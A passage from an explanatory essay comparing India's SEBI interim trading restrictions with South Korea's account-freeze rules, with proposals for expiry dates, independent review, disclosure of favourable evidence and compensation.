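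Some interim restrictions end without any penalty, even after a review has confirmed them. In September 2024 SEBI lifted the restrictions on 16 people and firms in an insider-trading case over shares in the software company Infosys. Rediff Money's *Sebi Lifts Curbs on 16 in Infosys Insider Trading Case* (2024) reports that an earlier order had confirmed the ban on six of them. Dropping a case doesn't prove that the suspects were innocent, but any who were innocent had been wrongly restricted.

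### How the two systems compare

| | SEBI's interim orders | South Korea's account freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Evidence that shows a violation at first sight ("prima facie") | Suspicion that someone used the account for unfair trading |
| Who decides | One full-time member of SEBI's board | The Securities and Futures Commission, in the first case |
| Notice | None beforehand; Copthall and Mansi had 21 days to reply | The bank or broker tells the holder afterwards |
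| Access to evidence | Material that SEBI relied on; Jane Street wants more | The announced rules don't cover it |
| Duration | Until further orders, or until payment for the market ban | Six months, renewable once |
| Scope | Trading and money | Payments from all or part of an account |
| Review | Reply and hearing at SEBI; appeal to the tribunal | Application within 60 days; answer within 30 or 60 |
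| Compensation | The Copthall order provides none | The announced rules provide none |

SEBI explains its restrictions much better than the Korean commission does. The Copthall order lists the trading orders share by share, so an outsider can check the sums and find the weak points. A Korean account holder may learn much less from a notice that the account is frozen. The Korean rules handle timing better, because a freeze ends unless the commission renews it, and the holder knows when to expect an answer.

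In India, SEBI can attach a suspect's bank account or other property for no more than 90 days unless a special court confirms the attachment. The same section of the statute sets no limit on how long SEBI may impound the proceeds of a trade or keep someone out of the market during an investigation. It also lets SEBI hold the hearing after the order, without specifying how soon. A market ban can easily do more damage than an attachment, so it is odd that only the attachment needs a court's approval.

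### Safeguards worth having

An interim ban should expire on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it. The Copthall order runs until further notice, so the firm has to persuade SEBI to end the auction ban, and SEBI loses nothing by waiting. With an expiry date, officials would have to show at regular intervals that the danger still exists. A ban from the whole market could expire after two weeks, which would be long enough to arrange a first hearing. The regulator can reasonably hold money for longer, but it should need a judge's approval to hold it for a year without a decision.

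Someone other than Varshney should decide on the renewal. He sits on the board of SEBI, which designed the closing auction, ran the surveillance and investigated the trades. Tiwari's *Sebi bars two entities, impounds ₹3.67 crore over manipulative CAS trades* reports that hours before Varshney signed the order, SEBI's chairman publicly promised immediate action against anyone who manipulated the auction and said that people who hoped to discredit it were mistaken. The auction was ten days old when the trades took place, and SEBI had a reputation to protect. In the order, Varshney sensibly tells the investigators not to let its provisional findings influence them, but that instruction would carry more weight if someone from outside SEBI heard the firms' replies.

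As soon as a restriction takes effect, the trader should receive any evidence in their favour, including earlier reviews that found no wrongdoing. Regulators may fear that wide disclosure would reveal their methods or overwhelm the case with requests for data, and SEBI is entitled to refuse an endless search. Requiring officials to disclose only the favourable evidence they already know about would avoid most of these problems. It would also improve the original decision, because an official who has to hand over a contrary report will want to know why it was wrong before restricting the trader.

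An outside tribunal can review a penalty quickly when the fault in the decision is simple. India's Multi Commodity Exchange fined a broker, Ventura Securities, on 28 September over position limits, but one of the people who signed the decision had left the responsible committee six months earlier. The tribunal cancelled the penalty four weeks later, according to Business Standard's *SAT sets aside ₹1.49 crore MCX penalty on Ventura over invalid order*. The exchange had to refund ₹17.6 million and pay ₹100,000 in costs, which was about 0.6% of the refund.

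Costs on that scale would do little for a firm that had lost a month's business to a mistaken ban. But full compensation might make officials too timid to act against a real gang, since one wrong decision about a large trading firm could cost the regulator tens of millions of dollars. A fair compromise would be to pay interest automatically, at a commercial rate, on any money held, and to compensate for lost business only if the regulator had ignored evidence it had or missed a deadline. Under that rule, Jane Street would receive interest if it won. Any compensation for lost business might depend on what the two reviews from 2024 contain.
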